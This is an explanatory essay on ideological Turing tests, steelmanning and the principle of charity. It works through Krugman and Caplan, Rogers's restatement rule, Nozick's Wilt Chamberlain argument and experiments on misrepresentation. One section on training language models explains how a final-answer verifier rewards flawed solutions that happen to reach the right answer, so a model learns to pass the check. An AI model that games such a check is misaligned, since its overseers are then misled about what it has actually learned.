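# Ideological Turing tests and steelmanning as checks on whether a view has been stated faithfully

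## What it means to state another person's view faithfully, and who can check it

The ideological Turing test checks whether someone can state a view that they do not hold. People who hold the view read the statement or question the person who made it. The person passes if these judges accept the result as readily as they would accept a statement from someone on their own side. Steelmanning is a related practice in which a critic builds the strongest version of a view they can before criticising it. Both practices respond to the fact that people often describe their opponents' beliefs in ways the opponents do not recognise.

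In *Books that Inspired a Liberal Economist*, Roell interviewed the economist Paul Krugman, who calls himself a liberal in the American sense. Krugman said that a conservative asked what liberals want may say they want everybody to ride trains, because trains make people more susceptible to collectivism. He called this answer "bizarre" and said, in effect, that liberals don't think that. The conservative in his example has the policy roughly right but gives the wrong reasons for it. A liberal who likes railways would more probably talk about traffic, pollution, or people who can't drive.

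That sentence about trains is a *reconstruction*, a statement of a view and its supporting reasons whose writer need not hold the view. Krugman is a *proponent*, a person who does hold it. The sentence is also a *straw man*, because it attributes a silly reason to liberals and so makes their position easier to attack. A *steelman* is the strongest version of a view the writer can build, whether or not proponents hold that version. For example, someone who knew a lot of transport economics but had never met a liberal might defend passenger rail with a careful argument about land prices around stations, and that argument might be better than anything most rail supporters have in mind. A *faithful* reconstruction attributes to proponents the commitments they have, neither weaker nor stronger, so even an excellent steelman can be unfaithful if it is stronger than the view they hold.

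Krugman's anecdote is also a reconstruction. He named no conservative who had said this about trains, and many conservatives would presumably say that it isn't what they think about liberals.

### Krugman's claim and Caplan's reply

Krugman told the story to support a broader claim about liberals and conservatives. Roell had asked him whether liberals feel free to ignore conservative arguments because they are sure they are right. Krugman answered that in his experience a liberal can say what somebody on the other side would say, "because people like me actually do listen", but a conservative can't do the same. He said the same of economists. A "saltwater" economist (a nickname for broadly Keynesian economists, many of whom worked at universities near the American coasts) could state the rival case, he said, but a fierce anti-Keynesian asked to explain a Keynesian argument would not get it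 remotely right.

Bloggers were quoting the interview by June 2011, and economists who disagreed with Krugman disliked it. One reply, published on the economics site Econlib (2011), turned the charge back on him. It challenged readers to follow Krugman's blog and newspaper column for two weeks without catching him attributing motives to other economists that they were pretty sure those economists did not have. The weakness of this test is that readers judge by their own hunches about the economists' motives, and the economists themselves are not asked.

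Within days, Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, pointed out in a post on Econlib that Krugman's boast was a claim about an ability, and that abilities can be measured. He adapted a test proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing, in which a human judge converses with a person and a machine without knowing which is which. The machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart. Caplan replaced the machine with an ideological outsider. He suggested hiding himself among liberal academics in a chat room while liberal readers voted on who the impostor was, doing the same with Krugman among libertarians, and betting on who would fool more voters. He also called the ability to pass such tests a symptom of objectivity and wisdom. That is a much bigger claim than that the ability can be measured, and either could be true without the other.

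Caplan expected Krugman to be proved wrong because of what economists are taught. He argued that nobody could get a doctorate in economics from Princeton, at least when he was there in the 1990s, without learning the standard arguments about market failure and Keynesian macroeconomics, but one could easily get it without learning how conservatives differ from libertarians. He added that a fair test must compare intellectuals with other intellectuals in the same field. If the novelist Ayn Rand couldn't explain Keynesian economics, that would tell us no more than if Krugman couldn't explain Robert Nozick's political philosophy. This is plausible, but neither man offered data, and the argument about what economists are taught covers only people with doctorates from top departments, while Krugman was talking about the two sides more broadly.

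Caplan's post introducing the ideological Turing test attributes to Krugman a slightly stronger view than the one he stated. Krugman's answer to Roell begins "In my experience with these things", and Caplan's long quotation starts just after those words. A commenter named Ben pointed out that without the preface, Krugman seems to assert something about all conservatives, when he was reporting his impression of some. Caplan could fairly answer that the cut changes little, because the rest of the passage is fairly forceful (Krugman goes on to say that the other side "has dogmatic views"). Still, a reader who had only the post could not have known that the qualification was missing.

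### The older rule: restate before you criticise

Sixty years earlier, the psychotherapist Carl Rogers had proposed a simpler check that involved no voting or disguise. He presented it in a talk at a Northwestern University conference in 1951, according to The Marginalian's *How to Fix Breakdowns in Communication* (2025). The *Harvard Business Review* published the text the next year and reprinted it in *Barriers and Gateways to Communication* (Rogers and Roethlisberger, 1991). Rogers thought that the main obstacle to communication is our urge to approve or disapprove of a statement from our own point of view as soon as we hear it. He suggested a rule for the next quarrel with a spouse or friend, that before speaking for yourself you must restate the ideas and feelings of the previous speaker "accurately and to that speaker's satisfaction". The Center for Building a Culture of Empathy quotes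 a slightly different version of the talk, which also requires both accuracy and the speaker's satisfaction. Rogers warned that the rule sounds simple but that anyone who tries it will find it one of the hardest things they have attempted.

He also imagined it at a larger scale. In a labour dispute, the union would state management's view in a way management could accept, without conceding that management was right, and management would do the same for the union. In a dispute between countries, a neutral group would summarise each side's views and revise the summary until that side agreed it was correct. So the person restating a view need not be a party to the dispute, and may try as many times as necessary. Someone who succeeds on the fifth try, after the proponent has corrected each earlier one, has shown that they can listen, whereas Caplan's outsider gets no corrections and has to know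 the view beforehand.

Anatol Rapoport, a game theorist who worked on conflict, applied the rule to debate. In his 1961 paper "Three Modes of Conflict", quoted in the encyclopedia article *Rogerian argument*, he credited Rogers with proposing that each opponent, before arguing his own side, should have "to state the case of the other to the other's satisfaction". This version leaves out the word "accurately", which Rapoport may have thought was implied.

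Most people now meet the rule in a third wording, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 2013 book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*. Dennett gave four steps for a critic, which he named after Rapoport and which The Marginalian (2014) helped to popularise. The critic first re-expresses the target's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." The critic then lists the points on which they agree, says what they have learned from the target, and only after that begins to criticise. The wiki page *Rapoport's Rules* reproduces the passage with Dennett's notes, one of which cautions that the formulation is his own, from memory of an old correspondence that he believed lost. Someone later pointed him to Rapoport's publications, where the first rule appears with credit to Rogers.

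Rogers, Rapoport and Dennett set different standards. Rogers wanted a restatement that was accurate and also satisfied the proponent. Rapoport's sentence requires the proponent's satisfaction, and Dennett's first step requires something close to gratitude. A proponent who wishes he had put it that way has received a better statement of his view than his own, so the critic may have moved from faithful reconstruction into steelmanning. Even under Rogers's standard, the proponent alone decides whether the restatement is accurate. Rogers gave no second procedure for cases where the proponent is satisfied with an inaccurate restatement.

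People who defend the rule mostly do so on other grounds. Sunstein (2026), in *The Ethics of Argument (with special reference to the Rapoport Rules)*, argues for a presumption in favour of following the steps in academic writing, judicial opinions and legal briefs, because they show respect for the target and because readers may be more inclined to trust a critic who follows them. He allows that an opening show of respect makes little sense when the target has made a plain error of logic or fact, or has argued in bad faith. A slightly too generous restatement serves these ethical and persuasive purposes well, but it would not work as a measurement.

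Critics also rarely follow the rule. In *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, Muehlhauser (2016) observes that the first step almost never happens in scientific and philosophical debates, and he grants that it is often not worth the effort. Rapoport himself was accused of not following his own principles. In *Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper* (1961), published in the same journal issue as Rapoport's paper, a fellow contributor accepted his principles for conflicts between individuals but complained of a "wide discrepancy" between them and the way Rapoport had just commented on the contributor's own article.

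### Endorsement and detection

Rogers and Caplan both ask people who hold a view to judge a reconstruction of it, but in different ways. In an *endorsement test*, proponents read the text and say how far they agree with it, or whether they accept it as their view. In a *detection test*, they try to tell the outsider's text from a real proponent's. Rogers's rule is an endorsement test with a single judge, who is the authority on what he meant. Caplan's chat room is a detection test with many judges, and the view belongs to a group.

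A text can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose, for example, that two people who oppose public spending on railways each write a paragraph in favour of it.

- The first writes: "Supporters of passenger rail maintain that it reduces congestion, lowers emissions and serves those who are unable to drive." Rail supporters read this and agree with every word. They also see at once that no supporter wrote it, because supporters don't call themselves "supporters of passenger rail" and don't "maintain" things.
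- The second writes: "I've taken the 7:40 for eleven years and I'm sick of begging for a second carriage. Ban cars from the city and be done with it." Readers take this for the real thing. Then somebody asks them whether it is their view, and most say no, since they own cars and have no wish to ban them.

The first paragraph passes the endorsement test but fails the detection test, and the second does the reverse. Endorsement depends on the claims in the text. Detection also depends on voice, local knowledge and signs of feeling, and a judge may give these so much weight that he misses a wrong claim. One commenter under Caplan's post, a former socialist, was confident that he could still articulate the socialist arguments but doubted that he could *sell* them now that he no longer believed them. Socialist judges might detect him by his unconvinced tone even if he got every argument right.

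It also matters who judges. The definition on LessWrong, a discussion site on reasoning and AI, requires fooling "outside observers", which is a looser standard than Caplan's, where liberals try to spot the false liberal. Another commenter explained that Caplan's standard is harder to meet because a liberal pretending to be a conservative would probably fool other liberals much more easily than he would fool conservatives. The other liberals may share his mistakes about conservatism and so accept a caricature as authentic. A view's proponents are best placed to notice the caricature.

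Proponents' judgment is still not final, because they can read carelessly or leniently, and they may have reasons to keep quiet. The management scholar John Gabarro, in a commentary that accompanies the reprint of Rogers and Roethlisberger, noted that where power is unequal, a manager may fear that an employee will say only what the manager wants to hear. If that manager restates the employee's complaint and asks whether the restatement is right, a yes is weak evidence that it is.

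### Answer keys, and questions that have none

Developers of language models have their own reason to care about such checks, which comes from how they train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, the procedure can mark an output right or wrong. Suppose a model writes sixteen solutions to a mathematics problem, and the answer in the answer key is 42. A short program gives a 1 to each solution whose last line ends in 42 and a 0 to the others. If five solutions get a 1, training adjusts the model's parameters to make solutions like those five more probable and solutions like the other eleven less probable. The process repeats with many other problems. For computer code, a set of tests that the code must pass can replace the answer key.

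A *verifier* is any procedure that decides whether an output passes, and so can supply a reward. The verifier in this example checks only the final answer. A solution that reaches 42 through two mistakes that cancel out earns the same reward of 1 as a sound proof, and the training reinforces it just as much. The model learns to pass the check, which is the same as learning mathematics only to the extent that unsound solutions fail it.

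Most philosophical questions have no answer key. Philosophers who have spent their careers on free will still disagree about which theory of it is correct. But whether someone has stated a theory fairly can sometimes be checked. Dennett's *Freedom Evolves* (2003) criticises Robert Kane, who defends a form of incompatibilism, the view that free will cannot exist if prior causes settle everything that happens. Dennett profoundly disagreed with Kane, but he took particular trouble to state Kane's position well and sent him the draft chapter. Kane wrote back that the treatment was "generally fair, far more so than one usually gets from critics", as *Rapoport's Rules* records. This left open whether incompatibilism is true, but Kane was the person best placed to judge whether Dennett had stated his version of it fairly.

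Stating a view faithfully is the part of philosophical skill that living people can check. Kane's letter does not cover other parts, such as noticing a bad inference or finding a counterexample. A person's judgment is also less definite than an answer key. Kane wrote "generally" and did not list the exceptions. He also thanked Dennett for conveying the seriousness of Kane's efforts, so it is hard to tell how much of his approval was for accuracy and how much was for respect.

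Someone who has died can't check a summary of their view. In the same interview with Roell, Krugman summed up David Hume's *Enquiry* as the lesson that we know only what we have evidence for, and that anyone who claims to have deduced The Truth is wrong. Scholars can compare this summary with the text, and present-day admirers of Hume can say whether they would endorse it, but Hume died in 1776, so neither group can confirm whether he would have accepted it.

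## Deciding which version of the view to reconstruct

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asks readers to imagine a society with whatever distribution of wealth they consider fair. Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star, then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of every ticket to his team's home games. A million people attend during the season, and he ends it with $250,000, more than anyone else has. Nozick asks what could be unjust about this, since the fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend it to watch him play.

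Suppose a socialist wants to reconstruct the libertarian case against redistribution and chooses Nozick's Wilt Chamberlain argument. She has to decide whether she is trying to state what Nozick wrote, what most libertarians believe, or the best case anyone could make for the same conclusion. These can differ a lot. A libertarian may well say that Chamberlain should keep the money because he worked hard for it, but Nozick's argument doesn't depend on hard work. An economist might think the best case against redistribution is about incentives, which Nozick's argument doesn't depend on either.

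If she wants to teach or criticise Nozick, she should reconstruct what he wrote and check her version against the book. She could ask a living author, as Dennett asked Kane, but Nozick died in 2002. A poll of libertarians wouldn't help much, because someone can agree with a summary without having read the book. A scholar who rejects the argument can still confirm that it is Nozick's.

If she wants to negotiate with libertarians or predict what they will support, she needs to know what most of them believe. Libertarians are the right judges of that, and both the endorsement test and the detection test are suitable. She should ask many of them, because they disagree with each other.

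If she wants to know whether redistribution is unjust, she needs the best case for that claim, and its proponents have no special authority on what that case is. She can look for false premises and bad inferences, and ask able people on both sides whether they can improve the argument. If libertarians tell her they have never thought of the argument, that counts against it as an account of their view, but it may still be a good argument.

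### Charity as a condition of understanding anyone

People often slide from one of these targets to another in the name of charity. The *principle of charity* is the rule that we should read an unclear speaker as reasonable, or as arguing well, when their words allow it. Some philosophers use it to explain how we can understand each other at all, and others use it as advice for critics.

Stern gives an everyday example in *How Should We Interpret Dead Philosophers?*. You and a friend agree to meet one weekend, and she suggests "Saturday 4th October", but the 4th is a Tuesday and Saturday is the 1st. You will probably conclude she means Saturday. If she meant the 4th, she would have to think that Tuesday falls on a weekend, which is a much stranger mistake than getting a date wrong. You still attribute a mistake to her, but you pick the one a sensible person might make.

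The term "principle of charity" goes back to the philosopher Neil Wilson, according to a note by Nicholas Griffin printed after Govier's *Uncharitable Thoughts About Charity* (1981). In 1959 Wilson proposed that, to work out whom a name refers to, we should choose the individual who makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. In an example much like Wilson's own, a man says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March and was married to Boadicea. If "Caesar" refers to Julius Caesar, three of the four statements are true. If it refers to Boadicea's actual husband, only one is. By this rule, the man is talking about Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage.

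W. V. Quine, who credited Wilson, applied the idea to whole languages. He imagined a linguist who must translate an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. If her translation has the speakers constantly asserting obvious falsehoods, she should suspect the translation before the speakers. Donald Davidson went further and argued that we can't understand anyone at all without charity. To know what a speaker's words mean, he reasoned, we need to know roughly what the speaker believes, but we mostly learn that from the speaker's words. We can get out of this circle only by assuming that most of the speaker's beliefs are true by our own standards, so in his view we can't choose to withhold charity.

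People sometimes take this argument to support more than it does. It gives the socialist a reason to assume that she and Nozick agree about what a ticket is, what 25 cents will buy, and thousands of other ordinary matters. She needs that agreement to find out where they disagree. But it gives her no reason to think that any particular argument of his is good, just as the man is still wrong about Boadicea under Wilson's rule.

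### Charity as a rule for reading arguments

In the 1970s, logic textbooks began to recommend charity to critics. Johnson collected their formulations in *Charity Begins at Home* (1981) and found that they differed. Stephen Thomas told readers not to treat a passage as an argument at all if the only argument they could find in it was obviously bad. Robert Baum told them to supply whatever missing premises would make the argument as good as possible. Michael Scriven wanted the critic to make the best, rather than the worst, possible interpretation of the material.

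Scriven gave two reasons not to criticize a clumsy version of an argument. It's unfair to take advantage of a slip of the tongue. And if you refute the clumsy version, your opponent can reword it slightly so that your refutation no longer applies, and you'll have to start again.

Sometimes reading a text charitably just means reading it accurately. Johnson used to give his students a newspaper editorial against licensing cats, which said that you can no more license cats than you can license the wind. Many of them missed the joke and accused the writer of a faulty analogy, explaining that the wind is not a thing and nobody can own it.

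Trudy Govier replied that "the best possible interpretation" has more than one meaning. It can mean "interpret as well as you can", noticing irony, qualifications and context, which nobody could object to. But Scriven mostly meant that the critic should make the argument as strong as possible, even if that requires dropping irrelevant material and adding helpful premises. Govier thought this confused building an argument with appraising someone else's. If we add enough premises to the surviving fragments of Heraclitus, she wrote, we can get arguments that a modern philosopher would find plausible, but we are no longer analysing Heraclitus's arguments. She was more sympathetic to a compromise in which the critic chooses the most plausible reading when the text supports several equally well.

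When a speaker has reasoned badly, a charitable reconstruction of the argument will be inaccurate. William French Smith, Ronald Reagan's nominee for Attorney General, belonged to two clubs that discriminated against women and black people. When senators asked him about this in 1981, he said that membership of an all-men's club, an all-women's club, the Boy Scouts, the Girl Scouts, a women's college or the Davis Cup tennis team should not count as evidence of discrimination. Some of these comparisons are silly, and a charitable editor could delete the Scouts and the tennis players and leave only the clubs, but this would hide how Smith defended himself. Johnson thought that if this was Smith's reasoning, he should have to answer for it. Govier agreed, and I think they were right.

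The rule of charity may not settle the reading, even when everyone wants to follow it. Scriven gave the example "She's a redhead, so she's probably quick tempered" and supplied the missing premise that most redheaded women are quick tempered. Johnson preferred "Most redheads are quick tempered". This claim is broader because it includes men, but it is easier to defend because the speaker no longer has to explain why red hair affects only women's tempers.

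The critic may also substitute her own idea of a sensible view for the speaker's. *A New Approach to Charity* calls this "cultural imperialism", in which an interpreter takes people from another culture or subculture to be claiming just what she would claim herself. A socialist who believes in rewarding effort could easily do this to Nozick, by attributing to him the reason for paying Chamberlain that she would find most sensible.

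Marcin Lewiński and Steve Oswald proposed a standard in 2013 that depends less on the critic's taste. According to Younis's summary in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (2026), an interpretation must be plausible in context and stay within the commitments for which the speaker can be held accountable, which can include things left unsaid. Nozick, for example, would be committed to the view that people may give away what they own even if he had never written it down, but he isn't committed to every premise that would help his argument.

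### Straw, weak, hollow and iron men

Critics can go wrong without misquoting anyone. In 2006 Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin distinguished the ordinary straw man from the *weak man*, in which a critic refutes the opponent's weakest argument and treats the whole case as refuted. Aikin and John Casey later added the *hollow man*, an invented position that nobody in particular holds.

Aikin and Casey illustrate all of these in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014). In their straw man example, someone suggests that the American Philosophical Association should amend its system of job interviews, and a critic replies that abolishing the system would be a bad idea. In their weak man example, a supporter of local food says that it needs less petroleum-based fertiliser, travels less far and sustains local farms. A critic argues that the fuel savings in transport are tiny, which may well be true, and then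 declares the whole movement absurd. For the hollow man, they quote a newspaper column that attributes an outrageous speech to "some left-wing men" without naming any.

They also describe an error in the opposite direction, which they call the *iron man*. In a television interview, the Republican politician Eric Cantor denied that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. The interviewer, Lesley Stahl, correctly said that he had. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that taxes were lower overall after Reagan's presidency than before it. This is a much better claim, but Cantor hadn't made it. Attributing it to him also made a straw man of Stahl, because anyone who thought he had made it would conclude that she had her facts wrong.

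That example matters because an overgenerous reconstruction can look like a harmless kindness. Aikin and Casey don't object to every such reconstruction. A teacher who turns a student's muddled complaint about John Rawls into a respectable objection may show the student how to improve. They object when the argument is unlikely to be relevant or successful even after repair, when the repair will take more time than people have, when it encourages the speaker to make more bad arguments, or when it makes earlier critics look as if they had attacked a straw man.

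A steelman need not do this damage. If the blogger had written "Cantor was wrong, but here is a better point about Reagan's record", he would have built a steelman without misleading anyone about Cantor. The steelman becomes an iron man when he attributes the improved version to Cantor.

Any of these distortions may be hard to notice. Oswald and Lewiński, in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, note that a straw man distorts somebody else's words, and argue that fallacies persuade because people don't recognise them. To catch a distortion, a reader has to know what the original speaker said, and many readers have only the critic's account.

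### Five versions of the Chamberlain argument

Nozick's argument belongs to his entitlement theory of justice, which holds that whether you may keep something depends on how you got it. You are entitled to it if you acquired it justly from nature, or received it in a just transfer from someone who was entitled to it. A further principle covers how to correct past injustices. Nozick contrasted this theory with *patterned* principles, which say that holdings should vary with some feature of people, such as need, effort or moral merit. The Chamberlain example is an objection to patterned principles and to principles that require a certain overall distribution, such as equality.

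A straw man might go like this:

> Nozick thinks that because basketball fans are happy to buy tickets, every fortune in the world is just and nobody should ever pay tax.

Nozick argued that a distribution is just if it arises from a just starting point through just transfers. He didn't claim that actual fortunes had a just starting point. He warned that his theory can't be used to condemn a particular scheme of transfer payments unless it is clear that no past injustice needs correcting. He accepted a minimal state that protects people against force, theft and fraud.

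A weak man can stay much closer to the page:

> Nozick defends the payments to Chamberlain by asking, in brackets, what people's shares were for if not to do something with. This argument fails because they could do plenty with their shares without making anyone rich.

Nozick does ask that question, as an aside in brackets, and the reply to it is fair enough. But his main reason is that if people are entitled to their shares, they are entitled to transfer them, and this critic hasn't addressed that reason.

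A faithful reconstruction would be longer:

> You may choose any distribution that you think is just. If people are entitled to what they have under it, they may give some of it away or exchange it. A million of them each choose to pay Chamberlain 25 cents to see him play. He is now far richer than they are, but they paid willingly, and people who stayed at home still have the shares they had before. So the new distribution is just too, even though it differs from the one you chose. To keep your chosen distribution, the state would have to keep interfering, either by stopping such payments or by taking back what people had chosen to give.

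An opponent can attack Nozick's Wilt Chamberlain argument without changing it. She might deny that a just distribution gives people an unlimited right to transfer their shares, or say that people who didn't buy tickets are worse off if Chamberlain can now buy political influence. A reconstruction can be faithful without answering either objection.

An iron man answers them in advance:

> Nozick argues that once society has corrected past injustices, guaranteed everyone a decent minimum and stopped the rich from buying political power, any inequality that results from free exchange is just.

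Many people who reject Nozick would accept something like this version. But he did not think the state could justly tax people to guarantee everyone a decent minimum, and his minimal state does not do so. Readers who took this version for his view would think that critics who complain that his theory leaves poor people without a safety net had misread him, as happened to Stahl.

The fifth version may be the most tempting:

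> Chamberlain has a rare talent and trained for years to develop it. He gave a million people a wonderful time. He deserves the money, and it would be unfair for the state to take what he has earned.

A libertarian could gladly endorse this, but Nozick's theory rests on entitlement, not desert. A principle that distributed wealth according to merit or effort would be a patterned principle, and Nozick intends the Chamberlain example to count against all patterned principles. His argument would work equally well if Chamberlain were lazy, or if the fans had given their money to a man they simply liked. In his reply to Rawls, Nozick says that whether or not people's natural assets are morally arbitrary, they are entitled to them "and to what flows from them". He doesn't deny that people can deserve things, and he criticises Rawls's reasons for thinking that they don't deserve the benefits of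 their talents, but his argument doesn't depend on their deserving those benefits.

The desert version isn't clearly stronger or weaker than Nozick's argument. It may be more moving, but it invites an objection that his avoids: nobody earns a height of over seven feet by training. Whether it is a distortion depends on whose view is being reconstructed. It is wrong as an account of Nozick but might be right about what most libertarians believe, which only libertarians could settle. If they prefer it to the faithful version, a test that relies on their approval will pass the wrong account of Nozick. A later section discusses how to score such cases.

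### The dispute over steelmanning

In *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), Rob Bensinger argues that people should stop treating steelmanning as a standard virtue in arguments. ("ITT" is short for ideological Turing test.) He says that what somebody believes is a factual question, and that replacing a mistaken belief with a better one makes it harder both to answer that question and to notice the mistake. He would rather people try to describe each other's beliefs and reasoning correctly, and he doesn't care whether they can also imitate each other's jargon. His standard is in effect closer to an endorsement test than to Caplan's chat-room test.

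Bensinger is more critical of "charity" than of steelmanning, because someone who offers a steelman at least admits to changing the argument. "Charity" can mean being friendly, correcting for one's bias against opponents, finding out what they think, or improving what they said. A person accused of being uncharitable may not know which of these she has failed to do. Bensinger also thinks people can easily use the accusation to dismiss any criticism that makes their conclusion sound absurd.

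The post quotes two people who were tired of being steelmanned. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, said that steelman versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, said that steelmanning usually ends up as weakmanning by comparison. The outsider thinks he has improved the argument, but he has replaced it with the best one he could think of, and the proponent may already have had a better one.

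The most direct reply is Zack Davis's *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024). Davis is usually more interested in the world than in other people's beliefs about it. He admits that he couldn't pass an ideological Turing test for believers in extrasensory perception, and he doesn't think he should spend time learning how. He also doesn't want his critics to have to pass one before they criticise him, because that would make it harder for them to tell him about his mistakes. If he repairs a faulty criticism, it might expose a real weakness in his ideas, whereas he would learn nothing by refuting the original. Programmers routinely make this kind of repair when they accept a colleague's suggestion with changes.

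Addison (2023), in *In favor of steelmanning*, defends a similar practice with an example. A friend sees that you are sad and says you should get a dog, because dogs are joyful. You don't much like dogs, but she also mentions that hers lies next to her and makes the house feel less empty, and you realise that you should get a cat. You have ignored most of her argument but still learned something from it. Addison compares a steelman to fan fiction about another person's idea, and recommends telling people when you are offering one.

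This is a good defence of steelmanning as a way to think about a question, but it doesn't justify attributing the improved argument to the person who made the original one. Davis and Addison want the best case, while Bensinger mostly worries about people who say they are describing an opponent's view and then describe something else. Much of the disagreement disappears once writers say whether they are building the best case or describing someone's view. The two sides would still disagree about which is more often useful, and neither offers data on that.

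Davis concedes that someone may think he is improving an argument while making it worse, which counts against steelmanning views you barely understand. Davis says that an ideological Turing test is then a crucial remedy. For example, the guaranteed minimum in the iron man version of Nozick looks like an obvious improvement to a social democrat, but Nozick would have seen it as giving away much of what he was arguing for.

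### What misrepresentation costs the speaker

People would have a strong motive to distort an opponent's view if doing so helped them win arguments, and the earliest experiment that Younis reviews suggests that it sometimes does. In 2009 George Bizer and colleagues asked people to choose between two fictitious candidates, and varied whether one of them used a straw man. The straw man made no difference overall, but it helped the candidate when the election was in a distant state and so mattered little to the participants. It also worked better on people who like to make up their minds quickly. In later French-language studies by Jennifer Schumann and colleagues, straw men won less agreement than comparable fair messages. They did worse still when the speaker introduced the distorted claim with *puisque* ("since"), perhaps because the word drew attention to the claim.

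Younis ran three preregistered experiments, each with 200 participants after exclusions, all recruited online and fluent in English. Participants read six exchanges about which of two charities should get a donation. Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity. Speaker B then restated A's arguments accurately, misrepresented them or skipped the restatement, before giving an argument for the other charity. B's own argument was the same in every condition, and the accurate and inaccurate restatements had the same number of words. Each participant saw all three conditions, with different exchanges in each.

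Each experiment measured a different outcome, on seven-point scales. The trust experiment used six pairs of words, such as "dishonest" and "honest". In the reasonableness experiment, participants rated how reasonable B's response was. In the persuasion experiment, they reported whether they agreed with the speaker, whether they found the message persuasive, and which charity they would choose. The table gives the differences in points, with Cohen's *d* (the difference divided by a standard deviation) in brackets. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

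| What participants rated | Accurate restatement compared with misrepresentation | No restatement compared with misrepresentation | Accurate restatement compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | +0.39 (0.34) | +0.35 (0.30) | +0.04 (0.04) |
| Reasonableness | +0.74 (0.55) | +0.67 (0.49) | +0.07 (0.05) |
| Agreement and persuasion | +0.15 (0.11) | −0.03 (0.02) | +0.17 (0.13) |
| Choice of charity | 0.00 (0.00) | −0.11 (0.08) | +0.11 (0.08) |

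Only the four differences between misrepresentation and the other conditions in the first two rows were statistically significant. Speakers who misrepresented their opponents seemed less trustworthy and much less reasonable, but they were about as persuasive as the others. Younis had predicted that they would be less persuasive. He suggests that participants judged B's manners separately from B's case, which was the same in every condition. It may also matter that A's own words were on the screen. Someone who hears only B's version, as people often do in politics, is much less likely to notice the distortion and rate B lower for it.

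Younis had also predicted that an accurate restatement would earn more trust than no restatement, but it didn't. The data are still consistent with a benefit of about a quarter of a point. The accurate restatements may also not have been very good. In a pre-test with 81 other people, they scored an average of 4.88 out of 7 for accuracy, where 4 meant "undecided", while the misrepresentations averaged 2.54. Speaker B also never tried to refute the arguments after restating them, and earlier research found that messages that mention opposing arguments gain credibility mainly when they also answer them.

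Above all, the participants in these experiments read restatements of other people's views, never their own. Rapoport and Dennett expected a fair restatement to affect the person who held the view, because that person would see that the critic had understood it and might then listen.

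## Asking proponents whether they endorse the reconstruction

Rogers's endorsement test needed only one judge, the previous speaker. A researcher who wants to know how well outsiders can state the view of a whole group needs a lot of judges, and also needs statements by members of the group to compare with. The procedure goes like this:

1. Recruit proponents and outsiders, and ask each of them where they stand.
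2. Ask the proponents to state their view and their reasons for it.
3. Ask the outsiders to state the same view, with the same instructions and at the same length.
4. Mix the two sets of statements and hide who wrote which.
5. Give the mixture to a fresh group of proponents, who rate every statement on the same scale.
6. Compare the ratings of the outsiders' statements with the ratings of the proponents' statements.

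The *genuine baseline* is the score that proponents give to other proponents' statements of their view. The test needs this baseline because people on the same side disagree with each other. Suppose rail supporters accept 70% of what other rail supporters write about trains. An outsider whose statements they accept 68% of the time has done about as well as the supporters themselves, and reporting only that they rejected about a third of his statements would be misleading.

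### Six hundred writers and twelve hundred raters

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, ran this procedure on three topics that divided people in Britain. They recruited 600 writers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research: 100 vegans and 100 non-vegans, 100 people for Covid-19 vaccines and 100 against, and 100 Leavers and 100 Remainers from the Brexit referendum.

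Each writer gave three reasons for their own side and then three for the other side. The vegans, for example, imagined chatting with another vegan and then with someone who wasn't vegan, and each time answered the question "What might this person say to you?" This produced 1,200 arguments on each topic.

Another 1,200 people, 200 from each side of each topic, rated the arguments. Each read 60 arguments, which covered both sides and came from writers on both sides. They knew other people had written the arguments but not which side the writers were on. They rated their agreement from 1 ("strongly disagree") through 4 ("neither agree nor disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Ten raters from each side read every argument. So when a vegan wrote a reason for not being vegan, ten non-vegans rated how far they agreed with it, and those ratings were the test of how well the vegan had done.

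The researchers excluded raters who failed both attention checks or who contradicted themselves, for example by both agreeing and disagreeing that vaccines aren't safe. The task took about ten minutes, or roughly ten seconds per argument. That is long enough to react to a short reason, but a rater could easily miss a subtle misstatement at that speed.

### The absolute rule and the relative rule

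Brand and colleagues set two pass rules before they collected the data. Under the *absolute rule*, a rating of 6 (agree) or 7 (strongly agree) counted as a pass. Under the *relative rule*, an outsider's argument passed if its rating was at least as high as the average rating proponents gave to their own side's arguments, rounded to the nearest whole number.

Suppose a vegan writes "I'd miss cheese too much" as a reason for not being vegan, and ten non-vegans rate it 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 2 and 1. Under the absolute rule, only the three ratings of 6 or 7 pass, a pass rate of 30%. If the genuine baseline is 4.49, it rounds to 4, so the eight ratings of 4 or higher pass under the relative rule and the pass rate is 80%.

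Something similar happened in the real data. In each row of the table below, the baseline belongs to the side the writers were imitating, because members of that side rated them. The thresholds follow from the published averages and the rounding rule.

| Who wrote, and as whom | Average rating | Genuine baseline | Threshold for the relative rule | Passed, absolute rule | Passed, relative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
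| Vegans as non-vegans | 4.46 | 4.49 | 4 | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans as vegans | 5.81 | 6.00 | 6 | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine supporters as opponents | 5.00 | 5.57 | 6 | 49% | 54% |
| Vaccine opponents as supporters | 5.21 | 5.96 | 6 | 54% | 54% |
| Leavers as Remainers | 4.88 | 5.12 | 5 | 46% | 64% |
| Remainers as Leavers | 4.97 | 5.23 | 5 | 44% | 66% |

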